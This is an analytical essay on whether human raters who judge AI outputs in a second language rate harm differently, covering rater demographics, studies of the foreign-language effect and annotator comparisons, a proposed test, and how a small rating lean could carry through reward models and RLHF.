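Whether second-language ratings compress or all drop affects the labels a project derives from them. Suppose a developer labels a text harmful if its average severity rating reaches a threshold on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the rating a text would need in the raters' first language for its second-language rating to reach that threshold. One column assumes that second-language ratings move a quarter of the way toward 5, and the other that they all drop by 0.6 points.

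| Threshold for "harmful" | First-language rating needed, with compression | First-language rating needed, with a uniform drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 7.7 | 7.6 |

At a threshold of 7, compression of the ratings toward the middle of the scale and a uniform drop are nearly indistinguishable, since both let texts that should barely count as harmful pass as acceptable. At a threshold of 3, a uniform drop still makes raters too lenient, but compression makes them too strict, because it raises low ratings and texts rated between 2.3 and 3 in the first language now count as harmful. With compression, a developer who sets a low threshold for a children's product could therefore get too many harmful labels from the same raters who give too few on a product for adults. Neither change would alter which of two texts a rater considers worse, as long as it affected both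 texts in the same way.

Random guessing would also compress average ratings by pulling them towards the midpoint. Guessing does not explain the results of the experiment on doubtful motives, because the ratings of plain good deeds barely moved towards the midpoint. But a developer who found compressed averages would need to rule out guessing.

To find out whether using a second language lowers all ratings equally or compresses their range, a developer could randomly assign bilingual raters to rate the same texts, from harmless to extreme, in their first or second language. The developer could then plot each text's average second-language rating against its average first-language rating. A uniform drop would give a line with a slope of 1 below the diagonal, and compression would give a slope of less than 1. If guessing caused the compression, the individual ratings of each text would also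 be more scattered in the second language.

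## Who rates AI outputs, and whether the effect should be expected in them

Most participants in the experiments were students who had learned a foreign language in class and seldom used it. Some AI raters fit that description, but others have studied and worked in English for most of their lives. Whether the laboratory results apply to raters depends on the proportion of each, and companies publish little about that.

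### Where raters live

The best-known early figures on raters' nationalities come from OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-annotation company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey, in which 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. The survey did not cover first languages, and a sample of 19 people from one early project is weak evidence about today's raters.

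*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger group of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. They made about 40,000 comparisons of AI responses for a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The table shows where the raters for three kinds of task lived, in rounded percentages.

| Task | United States | UK, Canada, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand | India | Egypt | Elsewhere |
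|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 57% | 32% | 3% | under 1% | 8% |
| Coding | 25% | 11% | 20% | 15% | 28% |
| Multilingual | 6% | 9% | under 1% | 0% | 85% |

About nine in ten of the general raters lived in mainly English-speaking countries, compared with just over a third of the coding raters. The multilingual raters had to be fluent in the language of the texts they compared, such as Chinese or Korean, and it was probably the first language of most of them. These raters judged how helpful responses were. The researchers had removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses beforehand, so none of this work was safety annotation.

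A rater's country of residence does not establish their first language. Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) includes a survey by the consultancy Oxford Economics of 914 people in the United States who work on Scale's platform, Outlier, 84% of whom had English as their primary language. Scale is a vendor, its report promotes the industry, and the survey excludes its workers in other countries. But Scale also supplied the general and coding raters for the NVIDIA dataset, so the figure allows a rough estimate. If 16% of the general raters in English-speaking countries had another primary language, they would make up about 14% of all general raters. Together with the 11% who lived elsewhere, about a quarter of the general raters might have been working in a second language.

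Another NVIDIA project, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used a very different workforce. Its annotators and reviewers labeled the steps that AI agents took while operating a computer. Of the 25 people, 56% were in India, 24% were in Nigeria, and the rest were in Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. All the annotators had passed an English test. The same company can have mostly American and British raters on one project and none on another, so any single figure for the industry is misleading.

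Studies of data workers in particular countries focus on pay and conditions. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan workers, run with the country's Data Labelers Association. It cites widespread English proficiency as one reason so many people there have entered the trade, but has no data on the languages respondents speak. Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, collected 639 complete responses from people on two microtask platforms. Their Arabic questionnaire asked about language proficiency, but they do not report the answers. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, assessed a site in the Philippines where the annotation company Appen employed about 1,400 data workers. Fairwork offered its survey in English and Filipino but does not report how many people chose each.

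None of these sources gives both the raters' first languages and the language in which they rate. The large AI laboratories generally publish neither.

### A second language that is hardly foreign

Raters are similar in age and education to the students in the experiments. The Kenyan respondents were about 27 on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. Of the Egyptian respondents, 74% were between 18 and 34, and 70% had at least a bachelor's degree. Many of the raters differ from the students mainly in how they learned English and how often they use it.

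English is an official language in Kenya, Nigeria, India and the Philippines, and many schools there teach in it. A rater in Nairobi who spoke Kikuyu at home may have done nearly all her reading since primary school in English. English is her second language, but not a foreign language as researchers use the term. Costa and colleagues would probably have excluded her from their experiments, because they set a ten-month limit on living in an English-speaking country.

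Rating work also gives people practice in English. Kenyan respondents who worked on several platforms reported working well over 45 hours a week, and the Egyptians averaged about 12 hours on platforms. The tasks include tagging photos and watching videos, so not all of that time is spent reading. But someone who compares English texts for several hours a day will soon become a regular user of English.

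Conditions in Egypt are closer to those in the laboratory studies. Arabic is the language of daily life and of most schools, and many people meet English mainly as a school subject. Many raters in Vietnam, Jordan or Brazil also meet English mainly at school. The coding raters in the NVIDIA dataset included many such people, but they judged code and explanations of it, which seldom raise moral questions.

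### Proficiency

If proficiency weakens the effect, raters who studied in English should show less of it than students who took a language class. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, reviewed 57 experiments from 11 articles to see whether proficiency matters. They converted each sample's average self-rated proficiency to a scale from 0 to 100%, and classed samples at 70% or above as high and the rest as intermediate. No sample had low proficiency.

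About 85% of the experiments that tested personal dilemmas on people with intermediate proficiency found a significant effect, compared with about half of those on people with high proficiency. Experiments with impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch version of the trolley problem, usually found no effect at either level.

The difference is less certain than these percentages suggest. For the footbridge dilemma alone, nine of ten results were positive at the intermediate level and five of nine at the high level. If proficiency made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Two of the four failures at the high level also have other possible explanations. One experiment tested Norwegian speakers in Swedish, which is very similar to Norwegian, and another changed the question to whether participants would let five people die by not pushing the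 man. Counting significant results also ignores how small many of the experiments were.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Dylman and Champoux-Larsson gave the footbridge dilemma to Swedish speakers in a foreign language. Those who read it in English, with an average proficiency of 78% on the review's scale, showed no effect. Those who read it in French, at 49%, were more willing to push than people who read it in Swedish. Proficiency could explain this difference, but English is also more similar to Swedish and much more common in Swedish daily life. Corey and colleagues combined their experiments and found that willingness to push rose as proficiency fell, though only two of their eight experiments showed this individually.

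The meta-analyses may disagree about the role of proficiency because they analysed it differently. Stankovic and colleagues analysed reading and listening separately and found a smaller effect among better readers, while the two teams that found no reliable relationship used an average across language skills. Such an average could hide a relationship with reading, because a person may read English easily but speak it poorly. Most raters' work is reading, so the separate analysis is more relevant to them. But one positive result out of three is weak evidence, especially when it depends on how the researchers divided up the data.

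Almost all of this research relies on participants' ratings of their own language ability, which were the only measure of proficiency in 86% of the experiments in the review. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues left out articles whose proficiency tests they could not convert to the common scale. A student in Italy who compares herself with her classmates and a call-centre worker in Manila who compares himself with American customers could give themselves the same score but differ greatly in how well they read English.

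The review also proposes four reasons why proficiency might matter. Less proficient readers might picture the victim less vividly, have more trouble suppressing an impulse to act, feel less concern for others and be less sensitive to the number of lives at stake. The last of these should make them less willing to push, not more, because according to research the review cites, people are more willing to push when more lives are at stake. The idea about vividness is more plausible for rating, because a rater who barely pictures what a text describes may also judge it less harmful. None of the experiments in the review tested the four reasons together.

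English tests like the one for *OSWorld-Pro* exclude the least proficient applicants, but passing one does not ensure that an applicant is proficient enough for the foreign-language effect to become unreliable. Someone with intermediate English may easily pass a test of whether they can follow instructions for labelling software.

### People who learned both languages early

Some raters in India, Singapore or the Philippines learned English as small children. Wong and Ng (2018), in *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals*, tested 86 university students in Singapore who had started learning both English and Mandarin before age three. They randomly assigned half the students to read ten dilemmas in English and the other half to read them in Mandarin. The dilemmas formed five pairs, each with a personal and an impersonal version, and students rated on a seven-point scale whether they would sacrifice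 one person to save the others.

Average ratings did not reliably differ between the two languages. Wong and Ng then looked at language dominance, a score that combines a person's history with a language, weekly use, proficiency and attitude towards it. For each student, they subtracted the rating of the personal version from the rating of the impersonal one, using the three pairs whose versions had received clearly different ratings. The gap was larger among students who were more dominant in the language they were reading (a correlation of 0.38). It averaged 1.5 points in the most dominant quarter and 0.7 in the least dominant.

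This could mean that people distinguish less between pushing someone and pulling a switch when they read in their weaker language, even if they have known it since infancy. But most of the students were stronger in English, so those reading in their stronger language were mostly reading English. In the quarter of students most dominant in the language they read, 20 of 21 read in English, while 16 of 21 in the least dominant quarter read in Mandarin. The result may therefore reflect a difference between English and Mandarin, or between the two translations. Guessing in the weaker language would also shrink the gap between the ratings of the two actions.

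The gap correlated with weekly use, proficiency and attitudes (about 0.3 to 0.4), but not with language history (0.04). Everyone in the study had learned both languages at nearly the same age, so this doesn't show that the age of learning is unimportant. The finding about use is more helpful. If dominance is what counts, the Kikuyu speaker in Nairobi might show no shift in English, the language she reads best, and might even show one in Kikuyu.

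### Languages of home and school

Research on Italian regional languages supports that possibility. People learn Venetian in infancy and speak it with family and neighbours, but rarely read it or hear it in school. By the usual definition, it is not a foreign language. Miozzo and colleagues nevertheless found that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they heard the dilemma in Venetian or Bergamasque, another regional language, than when they heard it in Italian.

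Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues (2024), in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, tested whether regional and foreign languages affect judgment in the same way. One group of Italians judged dilemmas in Italian or Venetian, and another in Italian or English. Process dissociation showed that both Venetian and English reduced people's reluctance to cause harm, and the reduction was larger among people who knew the language less well.

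Weaker emotion is a poor explanation for the Venetian result, because Miozzo and colleagues found that regional languages provoke as much emotion as Italian. Peressotti and colleagues suggest instead that people form many of their moral views in schools, public institutions and the media. Italians encounter little Venetian or English there, so both languages might bring fewer moral norms to mind.

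Many raters in Kenya, Nigeria, India and the Philippines use English in public settings such as school and work. If the foreign-language effect occurs because people have less access to norms in a language they didn't learn them in, these raters should have ready access to public norms when they rate in English and less access when they rate in a language they use only at home. A developer who moved them from English to their first language to avoid the effect could cause it.

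The Tanzanian experiment on the man who sacrificed a villager is evidence against the explanation based on schools and institutions. Participants spoke Chagga at home, and schools do not teach it, while Swahili is the national language, so that explanation predicts a more lenient judgment in Chagga. But participants judged the man more moral in Swahili, and about one point braver on the ten-point scale. Bialek and colleagues conclude that the effect extends to any non-native language, however people learned it.

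That conclusion is too broad for one small experiment. The researchers did not preregister it or measure how well participants knew Swahili. A single interpreter translated the English original into Chagga or Swahili, and nobody checked the translations, so a difference in wording could account for a one-point gap. Participants also judged only men who had chosen the sacrifice, so a higher rating might mean that they approved of saving more people, or only that they were more lenient towards everyone. It is also doubtful that people in Tanzania acquire Swahili informally, since primary schools there teach in it.

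The study still deserves some weight because it resembles rating work more than most laboratory studies do. Its participants, adults aged 18 to 82, judged someone else's conduct and lived in a region where AI companies recruit. Bialek and colleagues also cite a study of the Hadza, another Tanzanian people, in which willingness to make a sacrifice was about six percentage points higher in a foreign language, with a confidence interval from just below zero to about 13 points. Together, the two studies make it unsafe to assume that raters in East Africa are unaffected.

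### Similar languages and spoken texts

Swahili, Yoruba, Tagalog and Arabic are all very different from English. If the effect is larger for dissimilar languages, as Circi and colleagues found, raters who speak these languages should be more likely to show it. Individual experiments give mixed evidence. Swedish speakers with intermediate Norwegian showed no effect in the footbridge dilemma, which suggests that similarity matters, but Brouwer found an effect among Dutch speakers with intermediate English, although Dutch and English are also closely related.

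Winskel and Bhatt's study is a better comparison for raters in India because its participants had the same kind of language background as many of those raters. They tested Hindi speakers whose English was close to native level and detected no effect on the footbridge dilemma, the switch dilemma or dilemmas about contestants in a television show, though this is only one study.

Whether people read the dilemmas or listen to them seems to matter little. Brouwer initially reported a foreign-language effect only when people listened. Muda, Pieńkosz and colleagues reanalysed those responses and repeated the experiment, but could not confirm the difference. Brouwer did not find it in a later study either. So there is no good reason to expect different results from raters who judge recordings and raters who judge texts.

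### Which raters might show it

These findings suggest that the effect should differ between four groups of raters. The table covers only dilemmas like the footbridge, because too little research exists on how proficiency changes judgments of offence or danger.

| Raters | Closest evidence | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in a first language that they read often | The comparison condition in most experiments | None |
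| Went to school in English and use it every day | Hindi speakers with near-native English, early bilinguals in Singapore | Little or none |
| Learned English in class and use it mainly for rating | Students with intermediate proficiency | Slightly more willing to accept harm |
| Rate in a home language that they seldom read | Venetian speakers | Possibly the same |

The prediction for raters who learned English in class has the most research behind it, but the average effect is small and many studies have found none. The prediction for raters who went to school in English is less well supported because it depends on a few null results, an uncertain relationship between proficiency and the effect, and the assumption that the Tanzanian result will not replicate in a larger study. For raters who work in a home language, the evidence comes from Italy and may not apply to languages with a written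 tradition, such as Tamil or Yoruba.

The share of a project's raters who are affected also limits how much the effect could matter. Suppose that using English makes affected raters five percentage points more likely to accept a harmful act. In the NVIDIA dataset, 11% of general raters and 64% of coding raters lived outside the English-speaking countries. If all of them were affected, the average acceptance rate would rise by about half a point among general raters and about three points among coding raters. Both figures are probably too high, because many people outside those countries use English every day. On a project whose raters all learned English in class, the average would rise by the full five points.

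Raters also differ from students in how much disturbing material they have seen. A content moderator at Appen's Philippine site told Fairwork that after daily exposure to graphic material, "the content itself became normal to us". This habituation could make a rater more lenient in any language. A developer who compared experienced moderators in the Philippines with new recruits in Ohio might mistake the effect of experience for an effect of language.

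Developers could easily find out which of the four groups their raters belong to. The questionnaire that Wong and Ng used, the Bilingual Language Profile, covers history, weekly use, proficiency and attitudes for each language. A short reading test could check the self-ratings. For Egypt, Raymond and colleagues already have some of this information, because they collected answers about language proficiency but did not report them.

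## What comparisons of native and non-native annotators show

Annotation projects can supply labels from people doing much the same job as a rater, which the laboratory studies lack. Several projects recorded whether their annotators were native speakers, and the two groups often labeled the same texts differently. But the foreign-language effect is only one of at least four possible causes of such a gap.

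### Four causes of one gap

Suppose a chatbot explains how to read a girlfriend's messages without her noticing. A rater from Manila understands every word of the answer in English, but it troubles him less than it would in Tagalog. The foreign-language experiments try to measure this effect of the task's language.

Culture can affect a rater's judgment in any language. In an example from Parrish and colleagues, a user shows a picture of an e-cigarette and asks about packing it. Most raters would see no harm in answering yes, but bringing one into Singapore is illegal. A Singaporean rater would probably object whether the answer was in English or Malay.

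Raters can mislabel a text when they don't understand it. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) mentions "presstitute", an insult used for journalists in India. A rater who doesn't know the word may take it for a typo and label the text harmless. Native English speakers don't always have the advantage, because a non-native speaker in Delhi is more likely to know the word than a native speaker in Ohio.

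Working conditions include pay, deadlines and the number of items in a shift. A rater paid a fixed sum per item may never reach the one dangerous sentence near the end of a long answer about clearing out a garage.

Having raters work in their first language would remove the effect of the task language and prevent many misreadings. Raters would still judge by local norms, as when the Singaporean rater objected to the e-cigarette, and those in a hurry would still miss things, such as the last paragraph of a response.

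### Fewer comments labeled as attacks

*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared the labels that native and non-native speakers of English gave to the same Wikipedia comments. The table shows how often each group answered yes.

| Question | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a personal attack? | 20.0% | 14.4% |
| Is it aggressive? | 23.2% | 16.1% |
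| Is it toxic? | 16.9% | 11.8% |

The odds of answering yes were about a third lower for non-native speakers than for native speakers. This is consistent with the randomized experiments in which people judged wrongdoing more mildly in a foreign language, but not with Dewaele's survey, in which non-native speakers found most negative words more offensive.

Random guessing does not explain the gap, because it would have moved the non-native speakers' figures up towards 50%. Missed insults could explain it, because a reader who overlooks an insult will normally call the comment harmless. Non-native speakers would only have to overlook about 30% of the attacks that native speakers noticed to produce the gap.

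Women and people over 30 also labeled more comments as attacks than men and younger people did. When the researchers analyzed gender, age, education and language together, native and non-native speakers still differed reliably on attacks and aggression, and less consistently on toxicity. But the datasets do not record the annotators' countries, so the gap could come from any of the four causes.

Santy and colleagues asked 1,096 unpaid volunteers from 87 countries to judge how acceptable certain acts are or whether posts were hate speech. They compared the average ratings of native and non-native English speakers with the original labels in two existing datasets. For acceptability, the correlation was 0.76 for native speakers and 0.62 for non-native speakers. For hate speech, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.46. Pressure to earn is unlikely to explain these results, because the volunteers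 took part to see how their judgments compared with those of other people and AI systems.

Part of that gap arises because non-native speakers supplied less than a third as many ratings, which makes their averages noisier and lowers the correlation. A rough correction for this noise, based on agreement within each group, shrinks the gap by about a third for acceptability and by half for hate speech. The rest could come from culture, comprehension or the language of the task. Non-native speakers also agreed less with one another. Some may have misread the texts, but they also came from dozens of countries and may have held more varied views.

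Having English as a second language doesn't always produce a large gap in agreement with the labels. People who had lived longest in the countries that the researchers group as "Confucian" matched the acceptability labels almost as well (0.75) as people from English-speaking countries (0.76). Few people in the "Confucian" group are likely to be native speakers of English.

### Questions with a right answer

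Comprehension is easiest to isolate with questions whose answers do not depend on anyone's values. In the preprint *Rethinking Annotation*, Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022) gave 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian four tasks of this kind, such as deciding whether a review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. Some learners could use a dictionary and others saw a machine translation. The learners got about 7.5 out of ten questions right and took 6.7 minutes per ten questions, compared with 8.5 right and 4.1 minutes for native speakers. Intermediate learners did about as well as advanced ones, while beginners tended to get the harder questions wrong.

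Majority voting nearly eliminated the gap in accuracy between learners and native speakers. It cut the learners' error rate from about 25% to 18% (an average of 21.5 wrong answers on 120 questions), while the native speakers' rate stayed at about 15% (19 wrong answers). Most of the learners' extra mistakes must therefore have been individual slips. The mistakes that native speakers shared probably include questions with a doubtful official answer, which Yoo and colleagues suspected in the Korean film reviews. This is good evidence that pooling answers can correct ordinary misreading, but none of the tasks asked about harm or offence.

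Raters may also fail to notice that they have misunderstood a text. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate the offensiveness of social media comments in English. All had reported high proficiency in reading and writing English. Raters could choose "I do not understand this message", and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for about 6% of comments, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region around China.

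A button of this kind does not measure comprehension. People in those regions are unlikely to have understood English comments better than North Americans did. Some may not have realized what they were missing, and others may have worried that admitting confusion would count against them.

If misreading had added a lot of noise, raters should have agreed less in regions where most people learn English as a second language. They did agree less around China, but raters in sub-Saharan Africa agreed with one another as much as North Americans did. Culture and second-language reading both vary by region, so the dataset can't separate their effects. Raters also needed a high level of English to take part, so the dataset can't show how weaker readers would have answered.

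### Knowledge, membership and culture

A rater can understand the words of a text and still lack the background to judge it. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-C3MOD*, asked two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, to judge Korean comments in English translation. The students marked a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive. Korean annotators had not, because "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who cooperated with Japan's colonial rule, whom Koreans widely condemn.

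In a further test, three non-Korean participants judged 12 comments and got 22% right. They then judged the same comments with notes on the cultural background and got 61% right. The text was in English both times, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of cultural knowledge. But each round had only 36 judgments, and seeing the comments a second time may have helped.

In the same project, non-native moderators were right 73% of the time and Koreans 89%, but Park and colleagues warn against taking this gap at face value. The non-native moderators judged 28 comments on which three AI moderators had disagreed, while the Korean figure covers a dataset of about 40,000 comments, many of which require no special knowledge. The Koreans also had an advantage because the right answer was defined as the majority vote of three Koreans, including the annotator being scored. An average of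 89% under that rule implies that two Koreans judging the same comment agreed only about 78% of the time. English was also not the non-native moderators' first language, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task's language from the effects of culture and comprehension.

Other projects hold the language constant. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 fluent English speakers living in the United States rated posts about groups such as Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not ("amplified harm") than overlooked harm that members saw ("missed harm"), except in posts about Asians, where missed harm was more common.

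The figure of 27.5% is weak evidence by itself, because individual raters agreed only moderately and a rough calculation suggests that two random groups of three people would have disagreed on about as many posts. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence, because chance would produce as much missed harm as amplified harm. Suvarna and colleagues therefore show that group membership can shift labels among raters who are all fluent in English. If a project's native and non-native speakers differ in how often they belong to the groups under attack, their labels could differ for that reason alone.

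*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) also keeps the language fixed, comparing how people from different English-speaking countries label the same posts. It uses nationality as a crude proxy for culture, but second-language reading is not the obvious explanation when annotators from different countries disagree.

In the UniMoral dataset, speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish chose between two actions in moral dilemmas (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025, *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*). Their choices split almost evenly in every language, but their reasons differed. Spanish speakers put more emphasis on the good of the majority, and Russian speakers on following rules. These differences are based on about 80 people per language. Everyone read the dilemmas in their first language, so poor comprehension is an unlikely cause. But culture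 and language vary together in the dataset, so it doesn't show whether a Spanish speaker would reason differently in English.

### Slower reading and piecework

Reading in a second language takes longer, which can lower non-native annotators' hourly pay. In *Native Design Bias* (2024), non-native annotators averaged 3.27 minutes per example and native annotators 2.07. If both groups earned the same amount per example, the non-native annotators would earn about 37% less per hour. They would then have more reason to skim, and a developer might mistake the effect of skimming for an effect of language.

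In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) argue that crowd platforms reward fast work over reflection. They asked 30 crowd workers to consider how their own backgrounds affected their judgments of whether short texts were fair. The exercise encouraged slower deliberation, and some workers changed their views. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show how often haste alters a label, but it suggests that some labels depend on how long a rater thinks. Haste remains the least tested cause because none of the comparisons between native and non-native annotators randomly varied pay or time limits.

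### The same raters in both languages

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned bilingual raters to judge the same AI outputs in their first or second language. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), two annotators per country rated the fluency and coherence of AI-written stories in the local language and in English. Each pair's ratings had correlations of 0.7 or more in the local language. In English, the correlation was as low as 0.2 for the Indonesian pair and zero for the Egyptian pair. One unusual annotator could cause such a drop, and nobody rated the stories for harm.

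*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which staff from government AI institutes judged AI answers to safety prompts in ten languages. The material was relevant, but each language had its own annotators and its own set of answers. Zingaretti and colleagues had the same people rate in two languages, but only single words.

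The best model for a test comes from psychology. In *Foreign cultural norms are better accepted in the second language* (Hu, Casaponsa and colleagues, 2025), 20 Chinese speakers living in Britain judged whether sentences in Chinese and English made sense. One sentence said that a woman who had just given birth was advised to take a bath after "a few hours", which fits British custom, or after "a week", which fits Chinese custom. Participants accepted 67% of the British versions in English and 61% in Chinese. For the Chinese versions, the figures were 83% in English and 89% in Chinese. Participants gave much the same answers in both languages to sentences that were sensible or absurd in any culture, so poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation.

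In this small sample, reading in English moved participants between a quarter and a third of the way towards native English speakers' answers on both kinds of sentence. A language may change judgments by bringing its culture to mind as well as by being foreign, and a test that compared only a first language with English would not separate the two effects.

Translation can also create a false effect. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), the AI model GPT-4o labeled more chatbot answers harmful when they were machine-translated into English than when they were in the original Igbo and Swahili. Either the translation changed the answers or the model missed harm in the originals. Poor translations could produce a similar pattern in human ratings even without a foreign-language effect.

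### A decisive test

The test should use real AI outputs, from harmless advice to instructions for crimes. Some should open with a warning and then give some of the harmful instructions anyway, because a rater has to read past the warning to judge them. Vij and colleagues found such answers in Malay, Swahili and other languages. Pairs of statements that differ by one word would also help. *The foreign language effect in bilingualism*, a 2021 study of offence-taking, contrasted "Some Trump supporters are racists" with "All Trump supporters are racists", a known difference in strength that researchers could look for in each language.

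Half of the texts should be written first in each language, so that the English version is not always the translation. One translator would translate each text into the other language, and another would translate it back. They would revise both versions until the meaning stayed the same.

Each rater would then judge half of the texts in their first language and half in their second, and a computer would randomly choose the language of each text. No rater would see the same text twice, so none could try to match an earlier answer. The rulebook and the rating scale's labels should stay in one language throughout, since the language of a scale can itself shift ratings.

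Researchers would need two groups, each with the other's foreign language as its native language, to separate the effect of foreignness from that of the culture a language brings to mind. Costa and colleagues' second experiment used this design. It would also reveal whether translation had made the English texts milder, because both groups would then judge those texts more mildly. Foreignness can matter on its own. *Embarrassment guides language choice*, which covers 1,083 bilinguals and several languages, shows that people preferred a foreign language for embarrassing topics, and that this preference depended on whether the language was native rather than on its culture.

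Comprehension checks should test whether raters can identify what a text instructs the reader to do or whom it insults, and raters should take them in both languages. Excluding people who fail only in the second language would repeat the flaw in Costa and colleagues' first experiment. It would be better to keep everyone in the main analysis, then repeat it without the texts that a separate group of readers misunderstood. With a reading test in each language, researchers could see whether any shift shrinks as proficiency rises, without relying on raters' own estimates of their English. They could also pay a random half of the raters, again assigned by chance, by the hour and the rest by the item to see whether piecework widens the gap.

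Because each person rates many texts, the test would need fewer people than an experiment with a single dilemma. Suppose the true shift averages three percentage points, with a standard deviation of ten points between raters and ten points between texts. By a rough calculation, a test with about 300 raters, each judging 100 texts from a pool of 200, would have an 80% chance of detecting the average shift. The number of texts matters as much as the number of raters. With a pool of only 50 texts, even a test with unlimited raters would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of showing that the shift extends to other texts.

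## How a shift in ratings would reach a trained model

If a test like that found that raters lean slightly one way in their second language, some steps between their choices and the finished chatbot would shrink the lean, and others could enlarge it.

### From picks to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that links the scores of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers one of them. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, then

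P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a chance of 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. During training, an algorithm looks for the scores that make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. With many picks for the same pair of answers, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds,

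rA − rB = ln(p / (1 − p))

where *p* is the share of raters who picked A. An even split gives a gap of zero. If only 20% picked A, the gap is ln(0.25), or about −1.39.

Equal leniency towards both answers leaves the gap unchanged, so only a lean towards one kind of answer matters here.

### A lean in seven raters out of ten

In the household cleaners example, let A be the answer that lists the dangerous mixtures and B the one that withholds them. Suppose 20% of raters would pick A when reading in their first language, and that reading in a second language multiplies the odds of picking A by 1.34. Del Maschio and colleagues found this average effect, mostly for moral dilemmas. Nobody has measured it for chatbot answers, where it could be 1 or less, so the calculations that follow are only illustrations.

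The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.335, so about 25.1% of second-language raters pick the list. If 70% of the raters work in a second language, the overall share is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 25.1%, or about 23.6%. The learned gap moves from −1.39 to −1.18, so the reward model still scores the cautious answer higher, but by a smaller margin.

Random answers could produce the same result. If 12% of all picks were coin tosses, the share picking the list would also be about 23.6%. We can distinguish the two explanations only by looking at other pairs of answers.

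| Would pick A in the first language | Gap with no change | Gap with 12% random picks | Gap with 70% of raters leaning towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | −1.17 | −1.18 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.17 | 1.59 |

Random picks shrink every gap towards zero but don't change which answer scores higher. The lean adds about 0.2 to every gap, whichever answer was ahead. On the evenly split pair, it creates a preference the same raters would not have had in their first language.

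In a small dataset, a lean of this size would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 400 comparisons that pose this kind of trade-off, chance alone would typically move the share picking A by two percentage points in either direction, compared with 3.6 points for the lean. With 40,000, chance would typically move it by only 0.2 points, and the lean would still be 3.6. If the first-language share is the right one, collecting more picks from the same raters therefore makes the reward model match the wrong share more precisely.

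A reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated. A shift in ratings can carry over to those answers only if the affected pairs share a feature the model can detect, such as an answer that gives a warning instead of information. A shift that appeared in unrelated cases would be harder to learn.

### Close calls

The next table applies the same odds ratio to majority votes by panels of five, all working in their second language.

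| Would pick A in the first language | A wins with five first-language raters | A wins with five second-language raters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 80% | 94% | 97% |

The shift in ratings matters most on contested items. On the evenly split item, each rater's chance of picking A rises by seven points, which raises the chance that the majority picks A by 13 points.

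Raters probably disagree about many of the items they see. Lodoen and Orchard report that annotators agreed with each other 76% of the time at OpenAI and 63% of the time at Anthropic, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random. If every pair of answers were equally hard, 76% agreement would mean that raters split 86 to 14 on each pair, and 63% would mean 75 to 25. Real datasets mix easy pairs with hard ones, so an average of 63% suggests that many pairs split raters almost evenly.

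The last step of RLHF can then enlarge a small gap. In theory, if the algorithm runs until it can improve no further, the odds that the language model writes A instead of B become

original odds × exp((rA − rB) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. Suppose the original model writes either answer equally often. With β at 1, a gap of 0.20 leads it to write A about 55% of the time, which is also the share of raters who picked A. With β at 0.1, it writes A about 88% of the time. A weak penalty can thus turn a slight majority among raters into the model's usual behaviour.

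By the same arithmetic, the lean matters little where raters largely agree. On the pair where only 20% would pick A, a model with β at 0.1 almost never writes A, with or without the lean. Developers normally stop training well before this theoretical end point, so 88% is not a forecast. Still, a shift too small to notice in the ratings could be easy to notice in the model if raters are closely split and the shift changes which answer most of them prefer.

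### What guidelines and screening remove

A written rulebook leaves fewer decisions to raters' judgment. If it settled four out of five pairs and everyone followed it, the average shift across all pairs in the example would fall from 3.6 points to about 0.7. The actual reduction would be smaller, because rules are easiest to write for clear cases. The remaining pairs would tend to be the contested ones, where a lean has the most influence. There is some evidence that raters respond to instructions. Lodoen and Orchard cite work by Parmar and colleagues on how instructions from a dataset's creators influence annotators.

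Training raters on worked examples could help in the same way, if the examples include close calls and explain the decisions. Raters would learn little from easy cases about the trade-offs where language might affect their judgments.

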